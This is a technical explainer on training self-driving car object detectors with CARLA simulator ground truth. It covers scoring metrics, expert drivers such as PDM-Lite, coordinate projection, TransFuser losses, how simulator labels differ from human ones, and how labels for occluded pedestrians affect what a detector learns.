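# Training self-driving perception on simulator ground truth, and the gap to real sensor data

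## What a simulator knows and what a car can sense

A self-driving car's perception system works out what is around the car so that the car can decide where to go. Its main part is a detector, a model that turns sensor input into a list of objects. Developers train the detector on examples that pair a moment of sensor data with the correct list of objects. People have to write these lists by hand for real recordings, but a driving simulator already has them because it placed every object in the scene. Training on simulated scenes therefore costs little, but the resulting detector has trouble on a real car.

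Most of what follows uses the same example. A car is driving along a residential street. Twenty metres ahead, a delivery van is parked at the kerb, and a pedestrian behind the van, out of the car's view, is about to step into the road.

### What a detector takes in and puts out

Most self-driving cars carry two or three kinds of sensor. Cameras record colour and edges, which help tell a van from a bus, but a flat image gives distance only indirectly. LiDAR sends out laser pulses and times their return, producing an accurate but sparse cloud of points in three dimensions. Radar reaches further and measures speed directly, but its returns are sparser and locate objects less precisely. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) published *nuScenes*, now a standard real-world dataset, recorded in Boston and Singapore with six cameras, one LiDAR and five radars on each car. Their LiDAR is accurate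 to about 2 cm but reaches 70 m at most. An object 3 m away can collect 12,000 laser points, while one at 80 m collects no more than about 100.

The detector turns this input into a list of objects, each with a class (car, pedestrian, bicycle), a 3D box (centre, width, length, height and heading), a confidence score and usually a velocity. For the street scene, a good detector would output one box for the van, 20 m ahead and slightly to the right, parallel to the kerb, with a speed of zero and a confidence of perhaps 0.9. Many current detectors first build a bird's-eye view (BEV), a map-like representation of the scene from above, centred on the self-driving car, and then predict the boxes from it.

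A pedestrian hidden behind a vehicle is correctly left off the list of labelled objects, because she appears in no camera image and no laser pulse reaches her. The nuScenes annotators followed a similar rule, drawing boxes only around objects hit by at least one LiDAR or radar point. Once she leans out past the bumper and points land on her shoulder, she gets a box.

### How detections are scored

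Scoring a detector involves matching its boxes to the labelled ones. The older convention matches them by intersection over union, which is the volume two boxes share divided by the volume they cover together. The Waymo Open Dataset, another large set of real recordings, requires an intersection over union of 0.7 for vehicles and 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists, according to *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022).

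The same position error reduces overlap more for small objects than for large ones. If a detector places a box 60 cm too far forward, the overlap for a car 4.5 m long is still 0.76, which passes. For a pedestrian whose box is 60 cm deep, the overlap is zero, the same as if the detector had missed her. Caesar and colleagues therefore match boxes by the distance between their centres on the ground, with thresholds of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m. The misplaced pedestrian box fails the strictest threshold and passes the other three. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) gives another reason to match by centre distance, which separates finding an object from estimating its exact extent. Sparse LiDAR often provides too little information to estimate extent.

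Two fractions follow from the matches. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. If a street holds ten objects and the detector puts out eight boxes, six of them correct, precision is 0.75 and recall 0.6. Accepting boxes with lower confidence usually raises recall and lowers precision, so a single pair of numbers says little. Average precision (AP) summarises the whole trade-off as the area under the curve of precision against recall. The mean average precision, mAP, averages this over all classes C and, on nuScenes, over the set D of four distance thresholds:

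mAP = (1 / (|C| · |D|)) · Σ_c Σ_d AP(c, d)

Researchers report average precision on a scale from 0 to 1 or, as here, from 0 to 100. A single average over all classes can hide large differences between them. BEVFormer, a camera-based detector, scores 61.8 on cars in nuScenes but only 39.8 on bicycles.

The nuScenes benchmark also reports a combined figure, the nuScenes detection score. Half its weight is mAP, and the other half comes from the matched boxes' errors in position, size, heading, velocity and attribute (such as whether a pedestrian is sitting or standing). With mAP written as a fraction, the score is one tenth of 5 · mAP + Σ (1 − min(1, error)). A detector with an mAP of 0.40 and an average error of 0.40 gets 0.50.

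### CARLA and its ground truth

Most academic work on simulated driving data uses CARLA, an open-source simulator that Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) built on the Unreal game engine. It contains towns, weather, traffic and pedestrians. A client program sends steering, throttle and brake commands to the simulator and receives sensor readings.

The first version of CARLA offered ordinary colour cameras and two "pseudo-sensors" with no real counterpart, which return the exact distance and category of every pixel. It also gave the client the exact location and bounding box of every moving object in the town. LiDAR and radar came later. The project is still active, and *CARLA 0.9.16 Release* (MattRoweEAIF, 2025) announced tools for restyling CARLA's video with a generative model and for re-rendering scenes learned from real recordings.

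A simulator's ground truth is its exact record of each object's class, position, size, heading and speed. The term also covers human labels on real data, but those are somebody's best judgement of what the sensors recorded. CARLA renders its images from the simulator's record, which includes even a pedestrian hidden behind a van and her walking speed. Her position and speed are privileged information, meaning information that is available during training or data collection but not to the deployed system.

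Training labels can easily include objects the car cannot sense. The sample script in CARLA's *Bounding boxes* tutorial draws a box around every vehicle ahead of the car and within 50 m, without checking whether anything blocks the view. The simulator's ground truth can also omit visible objects. *nuCarla* (Qiao, Cao and Liu, 2025), which presents a simulated dataset in the nuScenes format, reports that the parked vehicles in CARLA's stock maps are part of the scenery, like walls, and have no accessible ground truth. In an unmodified map, the ground truth could therefore include a hidden pedestrian but omit a clearly visible parked van. Qiao and colleagues removed these vehicles from the source and recompiled the simulator.

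### Why developers want simulated labels

The obvious reason to train on simulator ground truth is that labeling real data by hand is slow. *The Why, When, and How to Use Active Learning* (Greer, Antoniussen and colleagues, 2024) estimates that one person could label 0.09% of nuScenes in a 40-hour week without software assistance, and 0.34% with it. The unassisted figure corresponds to about 114 seconds per box, a rate that *Transferable Semi-supervised 3D Object Detection from RGB-D Data* (2019) derives from a dataset of indoor scenes, where labeling 64,595 boxes took 2,051 hours. At that rate, one person would need about 22 years to label the 1.4 million boxes in nuScenes.

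This is probably the high end, because the figure comes from labelling furnished rooms rather than streets. Greer and colleagues put the weekly share at 6.86% for the fastest labelling tool they considered, which would bring the whole dataset down to under 600 hours. Hand labelling is expensive, but how expensive depends heavily on the tool. In a simulator, one more box costs almost nothing, although somebody still has to build the scenes and pay for the rendering.

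Simulator labels can also be exact. Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026) describe the box sizes in *FogDrive*, their CARLA dataset of about 133,000 frames, as "correct by construction". The only part of the annotation they had to audit was their test of which vehicles the sensors could detect. Simulation also let them vary the fog while holding everything else fixed. Each scene exists in clear air and in three densities of fog, with visibility of roughly 165, 100 and 50 m, and with identical traffic in all four versions. Nobody can record such matched scenes on a real road, because light and traffic change along with the fog.

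Simulators can also supply scenes that real data lack. Dosovitskiy and colleagues gave the example of a child running into the road, which is too dangerous to stage. Developers can also generate more of the objects that are scarce in real data. Qiao and colleagues put 20 bicycles and 20 motorcycles beside 40 cars in every scenario, because cars and pedestrians dominate nuScenes and detectors do worse on other classes. *From Virtual Environments to Real-World Trials* (2026), a survey, sums up the appeal of synthetic data as "scalable, controllable, and richly annotated".

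The simulator's stock of object models limits this control, however. A developer can stage a child running into the road a thousand times, but only with a limited set of child models. Qiao and colleagues had to leave out trailers and construction vehicles because CARLA has none, and *SynthDrive* (2025) argues more broadly that simulators of this type lack the diversity to cover the rare cases a perception system needs.

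### Learning by Cheating

Ground truth can do more than label images. In 2019 a method called Learning by Cheating used it to teach driving, in two stages.

The researchers first trained a privileged agent, whose input was an overhead map drawn from CARLA's ground truth, showing the road layout and the position of every vehicle and pedestrian. It learned to drive by imitating a hand-written autopilot on 157,000 frames, a little over four hours of driving. They then trained a second agent, whose view of the road came from a single forward camera, to imitate the privileged agent. The second agent had no access to ground truth at test time. Such agents are now called the expert, which uses ground truth and produces the training data, and the student, which receives only sensor input.

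Training the camera agent through a privileged intermediary can work better than having it copy the autopilot directly, because a trained network can be queried about situations the autopilot never recorded. The researchers compared the two approaches on the navigation task of the original CARLA benchmark, in a town and in weather absent from training. Direct imitation succeeded on 20% of routes, and two-stage training in its plainest form on 16%. The autopilot's recording holds one answer per frame, for the manoeuvre it actually made. The privileged agent can also give the answer for a left turn, a right turn or going straight on at the same spot, and training the camera agent on all of these raised success to 96%. The privileged agent can also correct the camera agent while it drives, including in positions that no competent driver would get into. Adding only these corrections to the plain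 two-stage training gave 64%, and adding both gave 100%.

The camera agent was the first to complete every route of all four tasks in that benchmark in the unfamiliar town and weather. The benchmark was easy by later standards, since agents could ignore speed limits and traffic lights. On a harder one with dense traffic, the agent completed 85% of routes. That fell to 39% after a revision of CARLA changed the graphics and pedestrian behaviour, but the privileged agent managed only 45% there, so the camera agent had little left to learn from it.

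Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) write in *LEAD* that CARLA researchers now use privileged experts "ubiquitously", though their study examines how an expert's extra knowledge can harm the student.

### Distribution shift

All of these results come from inside the simulator. A trained model has picked up regularities in its training data, and it can rely on them later only as far as the new data follow the same pattern. When they do not, the usual term is distribution shift. The term dataset shift means the same thing, as *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, define it as a difference between the joint distributions of inputs x and labels y in training and in use:

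P_train(x, y) ≠ P_use(x, y)

For a detector, x is a frame of sensor data and y is the list of objects in it. Their joint distribution is P(y) · P(x | y), where P(y) describes which arrangements of objects occur and how often, and P(x | y) describes what the sensors record given an arrangement. A simulator gets both factors somewhat wrong. Its streets hold a different mix of objects and situations from real ones (the content gap), and the same street looks different to simulated and real sensors (the appearance gap). The resulting loss of performance when the detector moves to real data is the sim-to-real gap.

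In 2012, Moreno-Torres and colleagues named the cases in which only one factor of the joint distribution of inputs and labels changes. They mentioned the cases in which both factors change mainly for completeness, calling them "so hard that we currently consider them impossible to solve". They had arbitrary changes in mind, whereas a rendered van still resembles a real one. But the 2026 paper on factorizable joint shift similarly concludes that unlabelled data from the place of use is not enough to predict the labels there meaningfully without assumptions about how the two distributions differ. Any method that carries a detector from simulation to the road without real labels therefore assumes that something stays the same.

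Simulated training departs from what a deployed car receives in three separate ways.

Simulator labels can include objects that the sensors cannot detect. If the training data put a box around a pedestrian hidden behind a van, the detector is trained to report a person from an image that shows only the van. A human annotator labeling the same image would not draw that box. Qiao and colleagues warn that unfiltered labels like these confuse the model and hinder learning.

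The planner chooses the car's path and speed from a description of the scene. A planner trained only on ground truth may not handle a box that is half a metre off or missing. Learning by Cheating trained one network to predict the privileged map from the camera image and a second to drive from that map. The predicted maps looked quite good on recorded data, but when the system drove, it met views slightly outside its training data, the maps became inaccurate, and the driving network failed. The system completed 32% of routes, and 62% when the training data included deliberately disturbed driving, compared with 100% for the paper's two-stage agent.

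Simulated sensor data also differ from real data, even when every label is correct and every labelled object is in view. For example, CARLA's basic LiDAR traces its rays against coarse outlines of vehicles. *Synth It Like KITTI* (2025) describes how those outlines had to change before a simulated laser pulse could pass through a car window, as a real one does.

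## How simulator state becomes training data for a detector

To produce labelled frames, a developer needs a program to drive a car through the simulated town. Many recent CARLA datasets use PDM-Lite, an expert driver that applies hand-written rules to the simulator's ground truth. *DriveLM* (2023) introduced it for CARLA's Leaderboard 2.0, a driving benchmark with blocked lanes, fast roads and emergency vehicles. CARLA's driving score is the share of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for infractions. On official routes more than 8 km long, PDM-Lite scored 44%, compared with 2% for the expert used to train a leading earlier model.

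How well the expert driver drives matters even if the data only trains a detector, because the sensors record whatever the car drives past. If it gets stuck at roadworks, the dataset fills with near-identical frames of the same scene.

### One step of the simulation

CARLA typically runs at 20 steps a second during data collection, so each step covers 50 ms. In the earlier residential street example, the car is doing 10 m/s and the pedestrian behind the van is already walking towards the road. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues, 2024) describes how PDM-Lite turns the simulator's state into a driving command.

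PDM-Lite needs a path to follow, but the benchmark supplies only sparse target points, up to 200 m apart. PDM-Lite joins these points with A* search, a standard shortest-path algorithm, over the simulator's graph of connected lanes. Where a scenario blocks the lane, the program shifts a short stretch of the path towards the neighbouring lane.

The program then reads the box, heading and speed of every vehicle and pedestrian and forecasts their movement over the next two seconds, assuming that they all keep their current controls. It picks out whatever should limit the car's speed (a vehicle ahead, a pedestrian, a stop sign or a traffic light) and computes a target speed with the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula from traffic research:

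acceleration = a · [1 − (v / v₀)⁴ − (s* / s)²], where s* = s₀ + v·T + v·Δv / (2√(a·b))

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its speed on an empty road, s the gap to the obstacle and Δv the rate at which the gap closes. The safe gap s* is the sum of a minimum distance s₀, the distance covered in a reaction time T, and a braking term that depends on the car's maximum acceleration a and comfortable deceleration b. The car brakes hard when s falls well below s*. Ground truth gives s and Δv exactly, whereas a real car has to estimate them.

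PDM-Lite next simulates its own car at the proposed speed and compares the car's box with the forecast boxes of the others. If the car's box overlaps any of them, it sets the target speed to zero instead. A feedback controller then steers towards a point further along the path, and a small regression model turns the current and target speeds into throttle or brake.

In two seconds the pedestrian covers about 3 m and the car 20 m, so they meet beside the van. By default, PDM-Lite slows down for her while the van still hides her, which makes it harder for a student model to learn the braking from camera images.

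For each saved frame, the simulated sensors record the same moment, and the software that Nguyen and colleagues released with *LEAD* writes out camera images, LiDAR points, radar returns, a 3D box for every actor, a depth map, a class for every pixel and a map of the surroundings. Training does not need all 20 of the simulator's steps per second. For *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) first saved every step and trained on every fifth. They then recorded again at four frames a second and got equivalent data at a fifth of the size.

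Saving the simulator's output to disk loses some of its precision. Jaeger and colleagues store depth at 8 bits, which leaves 256 possible distances, and compress the camera images as JPEGs. They also use JPEG compression at test time, so that the student's test images are not cleaner than the ones it trained on.

LiDAR adds a timing problem. *Supplementary Material for TransFuser* (Chitta, Prakash and colleagues, 2022) describes a sensor that turns ten times a second, so one simulation step returns only half a circle. Jaeger and colleagues store full circles and shift the points to correct for the simulated car's own motion, but not for the motion of other traffic. A car crossing at 10 m/s moves half a metre between the two halves of the sweep, while its label gives a single position.

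### From world coordinates to pixels

The simulator stores positions in the coordinates of the town, and the detector has to give them relative to the car. If the car is at (X₀, Y₀) with heading ψ, an object at (X, Y) has the car coordinates

x = cos ψ · (X − X₀) + sin ψ · (Y − Y₀)

y = −sin ψ · (X − X₀) + cos ψ · (Y − Y₀)

where x is the distance ahead and y the distance to the side. The object's relative heading is its own heading minus ψ. On sloping roads the full version also includes height, pitch and roll.

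Suppose the car is at (100, 50) with a heading of 90°, and another car is at (102, 70). The formulas give x = 20 and y = −2. In CARLA y increases to the right, so the other car is 20 m ahead and 2 m to the left. In nuScenes y increases to the left, so a developer who overlooks the difference will mirror every label across the car's centre line.

A camera image then follows from the pinhole model. For a point at distance d ahead of the camera, r to its right and h below it, the pixel is

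u = c_u + f · r / d, v = c_v + f · h / d

where f is the focal length in pixels and (c_u, c_v) the centre of the image. Take a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an image centre of (800, 450) and, for now, a camera at the car's own centre. The other car's centre is at horizontal pixel 800 + 1,000 · (−2 / 20) = 700. If that centre is 0.8 m lower than the camera, its vertical pixel is 450 + 1,000 · 0.8 / 20 = 490.

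To make a 2D box, the software projects all eight corners of the 3D box into the image and takes the smallest rectangle that contains them. If the other car is 4.5 m long, 1.8 m wide and points the same way, its 2D box runs from column 637 to column 751. The middle of the 2D box is column 694 rather than 700, because the near end of the car takes up more of the image than the far end.

The image does not contain the distance needed to reverse this calculation. A car 40 m ahead and 4 m to the left also has its centre at column 700, so the detector has to tell the two cars apart by apparent size, the road surface and other indirect evidence. During training, the label supplies the distance.

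The distance d is measured from the camera, so the camera's mounting position also affects where a car appears in the image. In the TransFuser supplement, the cameras are 1.3 m in front of the car's centre, while Jaeger and colleagues mount theirs on the rear of the roof, 1.5 m behind the centre. With the example's focal length, the same car appears at column 693 from the first position and column 707 from the second. A detector trained with one camera arrangement learns a relation between pixels and positions that holds only for that arrangement, so Nguyen and colleagues recorded the CARLA data for their real-world tests with the camera parameters of the real datasets.

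The lens matters at least as much. The TransFuser cameras spread 960 pixels over 120°, giving them a focal length of 277 pixels. A pedestrian 60 cm wide and 20 m away gets the same label with either camera, but is 30 pixels wide in the example camera's image and 8 in a TransFuser image.

Cameras are easy to move in simulation. Jaeger and colleagues add a second camera, randomly shifted sideways by up to 1 m and turned by up to 5°, and train on its images half the time so that the student learns to recover from small steering errors. They compute the labels for these images by putting the second camera's position and heading into the coordinate formulas.

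### What the network learns to output

TransFuser is a family of driving models for CARLA, trained to perceive the scene as well as to drive. In the version from *TransFuser* (Chitta, Prakash and colleagues, 2022), one branch of the network processes an image stitched together from three cameras, another processes LiDAR points on a BEV grid, and the two exchange information at several stages. The network also has four additional outputs that describe the scene, and the simulator provides their labels.

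Two of the network's outputs are predictions for each pixel of the image. The depth output is a distance, and its loss is the absolute difference between the predicted and true distance (an L1 loss). The segmentation output is one of seven classes, such as road, pavement, vehicle or pedestrian. Its loss is the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct class. This loss is about 0.1 when p = 0.9 and 2.3 when p = 0.1.

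The other two outputs are defined on the BEV grid, whose 64 × 64 half-metre cells cover 32 m ahead and 16 m to each side. One classifies each cell as road, lane marking or other, again with a cross-entropy loss, and the other detects vehicles.

For every cell, the vehicle detector predicts a score for the presence of a vehicle's centre. The label peaks at each true centre and falls off around it, so a prediction that is slightly off is penalised less than one that is far away. Nearly all of the 4,096 cells are empty and easy to classify, and together they would dominate an ordinary loss. Chitta and colleagues therefore use a focal loss, which in its basic form multiplies the cross-entropy by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability given to the correct class and γ is usually 2. A prediction with p = 0.9 keeps 1% of its weight, and one with p = 0.1 keeps 81%.

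The heading has two parts, one of twelve 30° bins, trained with a cross-entropy loss, and a remainder. The remainder is trained with an L1 loss, as are the other numbers that complete the box: length, width and the two offsets of the centre within its cell. If the example car moves 20 cm further away and turns by 40°, its centre falls in the cell that begins 20 m ahead, with an offset of 20 cm, and its heading splits into the 30° bin and a remainder of 10°. Only cells that contain a vehicle's centre count towards the heading and size losses.

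This box has no height, so it is a rectangle on the map, unlike the 3D boxes that nuScenes scores. TransFuser++, the successor by Jaeger and colleagues, distinguishes 11 classes on the BEV grid and detects pedestrians, stop signs and traffic lights as well as vehicles. Its BEV loss covers only the cells that the camera can see, because LiDAR alone cannot identify some classes, such as the colour of a traffic light.

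Training minimises a weighted sum of all the losses:

L = w₁·L_drive + w₂·L_depth + w₃·L_image + w₄·L_BEV + w₅·L_box

Jaeger and colleagues give every loss term the same weight and scale the weights to sum to 1. The terms can still have unequal influence, because an error in metres and a negative logarithm have different typical sizes.

### Where the driving labels come in

Only L_drive uses labels from the expert. In TransFuser, it is the L1 distance between four predicted future positions of the car and the four positions the expert's car later reached. TransFuser++ predicts the path and a target speed separately. Zimmerlin and colleagues adapted it to PDM-Lite, whose target speeds range continuously up to 20 m/s, by splitting the weight of each label between the two nearest of eight fixed speeds. For example, a target of 3 m/s becomes 25% "stop" and 75% "4 m/s".

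In principle, a network could learn perception from the driving loss alone, but the driving labels provide little information. TransFuser's driving labels are eight numbers per frame, two coordinates for each of four future positions, while each of the 112,640 pixels in its input image has a depth and a class. The driving labels are also ambiguous, because when the expert stops, the four positions bunch together in the same way whether the cause is a pedestrian, a queue or a red light.

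Chitta and colleagues tested this by removing the perception losses. With all four losses, the worst and best of three training runs reached driving scores of 49 and 57 on long CARLA routes and completed 91% and 92% of the distance. With none, the driving score was 44 and completion was 78%. Removing only one loss made no clear difference. The drop in completion is the more reliable result because the driving score is noisy. A single trained model scored anywhere from 44 to 59 when they repeated the same evaluation.

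The order of training also matters. Jaeger and colleagues trained the network on the perception losses first and then on all the losses together, which raised the driving score from 50 to 54 in towns absent from training. Doubling the length of ordinary training did not help. When they froze the pretrained part and trained only the driving part on top, the score fell to 44, so features learned for perception alone were not enough for driving. Zimmerlin and colleagues saw a smaller gain from perception pretraining, from 85 to 87, on short routes. The released *LEAD* code still trains on the perception losses first.

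An explicit list of objects can also help the driving program directly. A stop marking painted on the road leaves the view of TransFuser++'s rear-mounted camera once the car is on top of it, and the model often drove on without stopping. Jaeger and colleagues kept the last detected stop-sign box in memory and made the car brake whenever it was on that box. Stop-sign violations fell from 1.35 to 0.26 per kilometre, and the driving score rose from 60 to 70.

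Separating perception labels from driving labels also helps when a detector has to work on real roads. The perception labels give the positions of objects, while the driving labels record how PDM-Lite drives. When Nguyen and colleagues combined CARLA data with real recordings, they used only the perception labels from CARLA, because the expert's driving style differs from that of human drivers. *Analysis of a Modular Autonomous Driving Architecture* (2024) describes a CARLA challenge entry that did not need driving labels. The team gave its own planner exact object data from the simulator, let it drive for about 12 hours in varying weather and light, and trained an object detector on the recordings.

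### How much data, and of what

Chitta and colleagues trained on 228,000 frames at two frames per second, or about 32 hours of driving. *LEAD* has 73 hours, which Nguyen and colleagues store in roughly 200 GB. The 1,000 labelled scenes in nuScenes last 20 seconds each, or about five and a half hours in total.

The public *PDM-Lite Dataset for CARLA Leaderboard 2.0* contains 581,662 frames, which is probably 40 hours at four frames a second. Its description gives two frames a second, which would make 81 hours, but *DriveLM* gives four for the same expert. Nguyen and colleagues also first collected a 40-hour set to match the original.

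An hour of such data contains more traffic scenarios than an hour on a real road. *SimLingo* (2025), which also collected its data with PDM-Lite, cut the long benchmark routes into short segments, each around a single scenario, to avoid recording empty stretches of straight road. According to *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026), SimLingo and TransFuser++ also repeat rare scenarios until the types are evenly represented. The developers' choice of scenarios is therefore part of the content gap between simulated and real streets.

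The public PDM-Lite dataset includes only routes that the expert finished without an infraction, and Jaeger and colleagues applied the same rule. This prevents the student from copying bad driving, but it also removes any frames in which the expert hit something.

Zimmerlin and colleagues dropped about half of all frames with no loss in driving performance. They kept every frame in which the target speed or the path changed noticeably, plus 14% of the rest. That rule would not suit a detector, because a car waiting at a red light has the same driving label for a minute while the crossing traffic produces a new set of bounding boxes in every frame.

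*PlanRL* (2026) notes that PDM-Lite needs different hand-set parameters for different scenarios, which takes a lot of manual work. The alternative is to train an expert. *PRIBOOT* (Coelho, Oliveira and colleagues, 2024) trained one on logs of human driving, with an overhead picture drawn from ground truth as its input, and it reached a driving score of 20% on Leaderboard 2.0. Bench2Drive, the other popular source of CARLA training data, comes from an expert trained by trial and error. Simulator labels are exact only if the code that exports them is correct, and *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* reports "various known label bugs" in Bench2Drive. It uses data newly collected on the *SimLingo* routes instead.

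### How real labels differ

Even correctly exported simulator labels differ from human ones, apart from any difference between simulated and real sensors. The most basic difference is in the bounding boxes. A simulated van's box has the dimensions of its 3D model, whichever sides face the sensor. An annotator labeling a real recording fits the box to the laser points, which cover only those sides.

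In *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real*, Lim, Jeon and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Korean street recordings inside a simulator, mainly to generate realistic training images. They had to find a vehicle model of the right size for every annotated vehicle. They note that a box drawn from a single LiDAR sweep tends to be too small because of occlusion and missing returns. The points usually form an L when two sides of the vehicle are visible, or an I when only one is. Annotators anchor the box on the nearest corner, which Lim and colleagues call the "only physical measurement" among the four corners. They therefore used the largest length, width and height that each vehicle had while it was in view, and positioned the simulated vehicle by its near corner rather than its centre.

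Suppose the parked van is 6 m long but the laser points reach only 5 m along its side, so the annotator draws a 5 m box. The near end is in the right place, but the centre is half a metre too close. If a detector trained in simulation outputs the true 6 m box, its overlap with the human label is 5/6, or 0.83. If the human box is also 10% short in width and height, the overlap falls to 0.675. That is below the 0.7 that the Waymo benchmark requires for vehicles, so the detector's correct box would count as an error.

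Part of any measured sim-to-real gap can therefore come from how annotators label objects. The share depends on the dataset, because annotators who follow an object through a whole recording see more of its sides and can correct its labelled size.

Class lists differ as well. A comparison in *TUMTraf V2X Cooperative Perception Dataset* (2024) includes three CARLA datasets with one object class each and four real ones with between 5 and 10. A2D2, a real dataset from Audi, has 14 classes. The rules for which objects get a box vary just as much:

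| Labels | Source of the boxes | Classes | Objects that get a box |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser | simulator | vehicles only | those on the 32 × 32 m grid ahead |
| TransFuser++ | simulator | vehicles, pedestrians, stop signs, red or yellow lights | vehicles and pedestrians within LiDAR range; signs and lights that apply to the car |
| nuScenes | annotators | 10 in the detection benchmark | those with at least one LiDAR or radar point |
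| A2D2 | annotators | 14 | those with LiDAR points in the front camera's view |

Some of these classes have no counterpart in real sensor data. The traffic-light box in TransFuser++ surrounds the stop line on the road rather than the lamp, and exists only if the light applies to the car. A human annotator working from LiDAR points would have nothing to draw it around. Simulator labels can also be coarser than real ones. Coelho and colleagues observe that the overhead maps used by earlier CARLA experts put all vehicles into one class. A detector trained on such labels cannot score on the separate nuScenes classes for buses, motorcycles and bicycles.

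Range limits cause a similar problem. TransFuser++'s grid ends 32 m in front of the car, so every vehicle beyond that counts as background in training. The nuScenes benchmark includes cars up to 50 m away, and a detector trained with the shorter limit would miss every car between 32 m and 50 m ahead, however realistic its training images.

A developer can correct mismatched class lists and ranges by re-exporting the simulator's state under the target dataset's rules, as nuCarla does for nuScenes. Handling occlusion requires a proper test of what the sensors could detect. Matching box sizes to the human labels is awkward because the developer would have to shrink correct simulated boxes to the part that the laser reaches.

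## Labels for objects the sensors cannot see

When the training data include a box for a pedestrian hidden behind a van, or a stop the expert made because of her, nothing in the model's input explains the label. The model's best prediction is then an average over everything that might be behind the van.

### What a detector learns from a hidden pedestrian

Suppose a detector has to output the probability p that a pedestrian is standing behind a parked van. Its images show only the van, so it has to give the same p whether or not she is there. If she is there in a fraction q of the training scenes, the average cross-entropy loss is

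L(p) = −q · log p − (1 − q) · log(1 − p)

The derivative of the expected cross-entropy loss with respect to the network's output p is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero at p = q. The best output is therefore q, the fraction of vans that look like this one with a pedestrian hidden behind them. A bigger network or more data from the same simulator will not change that, because the images do not show whether a pedestrian is there.

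Suppose, for illustration, that pedestrians stand behind 30% of simulated vans and 1% of real ones. The simulated figure could plausibly be that high because developers fill these datasets with staged hazards, and a person stepping out from behind a parked vehicle is a common one. The detector learns to output a confidence of about 0.3 at every van, which is correct in the simulator. On real streets with 1,000 parked vans, it reports 1,000 hidden pedestrians at that confidence, but only 10 exist.

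The consequences depend on the confidence at which the planner starts to react. If the car brakes for any detection above 0.25, it brakes for every parked van. Raising the threshold to 0.4 stops these false alarms, but the car then also ignores any real pedestrian detected with a confidence between 0.25 and 0.4, such as someone far away or half hidden.

Average precision understates the problem. Suppose the same streets also contain 1,000 visible pedestrians, and the detector finds 800 of them with a confidence above 0.3 and another 100 with less. With no false detections, its average precision for pedestrians would be 90. Adding the 1,000 phantom boxes, ranked between the two groups, cuts precision over the last 100 detected pedestrians from 1 to below a half but lowers average precision only to about 85. A developer could easily attribute this drop to differences in image quality.

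The example is a bad case because the hidden person is always in the same spot. If the 30% chance of a pedestrian were spread evenly over ten cells of a BEV grid, a detector that scores each cell would output only 0.03 per cell. Staged scenarios that always place the pedestrian at the same offset from the van are therefore more harmful than ones that vary the position. The focal loss also raises the score. At γ = 2, the best output for a 30% event is about 0.42 instead of 0.3, because easy cases count for less.

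### Detectors trained with and without poorly visible objects

The closest thing to a direct measurement is in *TANet++*, where Ma (2021) retrained an existing LiDAR detector on JRDB, a set of real recordings from a robot moving among people. Before training, Ma removed every object that was more than 15 m away, had fewer than 10 laser points or was marked by the annotators as fully occluded. With the same network and settings, average precision on the test set rose from 54.9 to 63.9. Ma argues that a detector cannot tell an object with a handful of points from background, so training on such objects produces false positives.

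Nine points is a large gain for deleting labels, but Ma applied all three filters together, so it is unclear how much came from removing the labels of hidden objects.

Evidence from simulated data is weaker. *Monocular Per-Object Distance Estimation with Masked Object Modeling* (2024) used MOTSynth, a synthetic pedestrian dataset that labels even people completely hidden behind walls. The researchers had hoped the extra variety would help the model generalise, but found that it hurt performance, so they dropped everyone who was out of the camera's view or more than 70 m away. They give no figures for this step. They also dropped these people from the test data, which makes the test easier.

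No published experiment appears to have trained the same detector on simulated driving data with and without boxes for hidden objects, keeping everything else fixed. I expect the detector trained without those boxes to do better on real data, but the size of the gain is unknown.

Results are more mixed for occupancy prediction, a task closely related to detection in which a model divides the space around the car into small cubes, or voxels, and predicts what fills each one. *Fully Sparse 3D Occupancy Prediction* (2023) compared models trained on real data with and without a mask that leaves non-visible voxels out of the loss. The mask improved predictions for foreground classes, because the labels for unscanned voxels are ambiguous. It worsened predictions for background classes such as the road surface, and the models trained without it predicted depth more accurately. *FMOcc* (2025) reports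 a similar trade-off, in which masks speed up learning but can lead the model to ignore everything outside the visible region.

Masking a region and deleting a box have different effects, which matters when applying these results to detectors. If a pedestrian is hidden behind a van, masking the space behind the van gives the model no training signal there, so its output for that space could be anything. Deleting the pedestrian's box labels the space as background, so the detector learns to report nothing there. For a single-frame detector, deletion matches what a human annotator would have done.

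Human-labeled boxes in nuScenes are supposed to contain at least one LiDAR or radar point, but *Far3Det* (2022) found that 15.6% of the dataset's annotated objects have no LiDAR points. About a third of these are in plain view but too far away to return a laser pulse. The rest, roughly a tenth of all annotated objects, are hidden behind something else, and their boxes are interpolated between frames in which the object was visible. The benchmark excludes objects without LiDAR points from scoring by default, but they remain in the data.

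Researchers who train on nuScenes differ in how they treat hidden objects. *CycleBEV* (2026), which predicts BEV maps of vehicles and pedestrians from camera images, trains on all objects regardless of visibility. *Open-Vocabulary BEV Segmentation with 3D-Aware Geometric Constraints* (2026) scores its model only on objects at least 40% visible. A developer who wants simulated labels to match the nuScenes labels therefore has to decide which visibility rule to follow.

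### Objects that have passed out of view

There is a good argument for keeping the labels of some hidden objects. Many current detectors combine several frames, and the best score such a detector can give a hidden pedestrian is how often one is really there, given everything in its memory. If a pedestrian walked behind a van one second ago, that frequency is close to 1. Deleting her box would train the detector to stop reporting her just as she becomes a hazard.

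Earlier benchmarks for occupancy prediction use only the current frame to decide which regions to score. *PanoBench* (2026) also scores an object that is hidden now but was visible within a window of recent frames, and it scores the whole object once any part of it has been visible. *PanoBench* argues that single-frame masks reward models for getting the visible surfaces right but ignore the complete shapes behind them.

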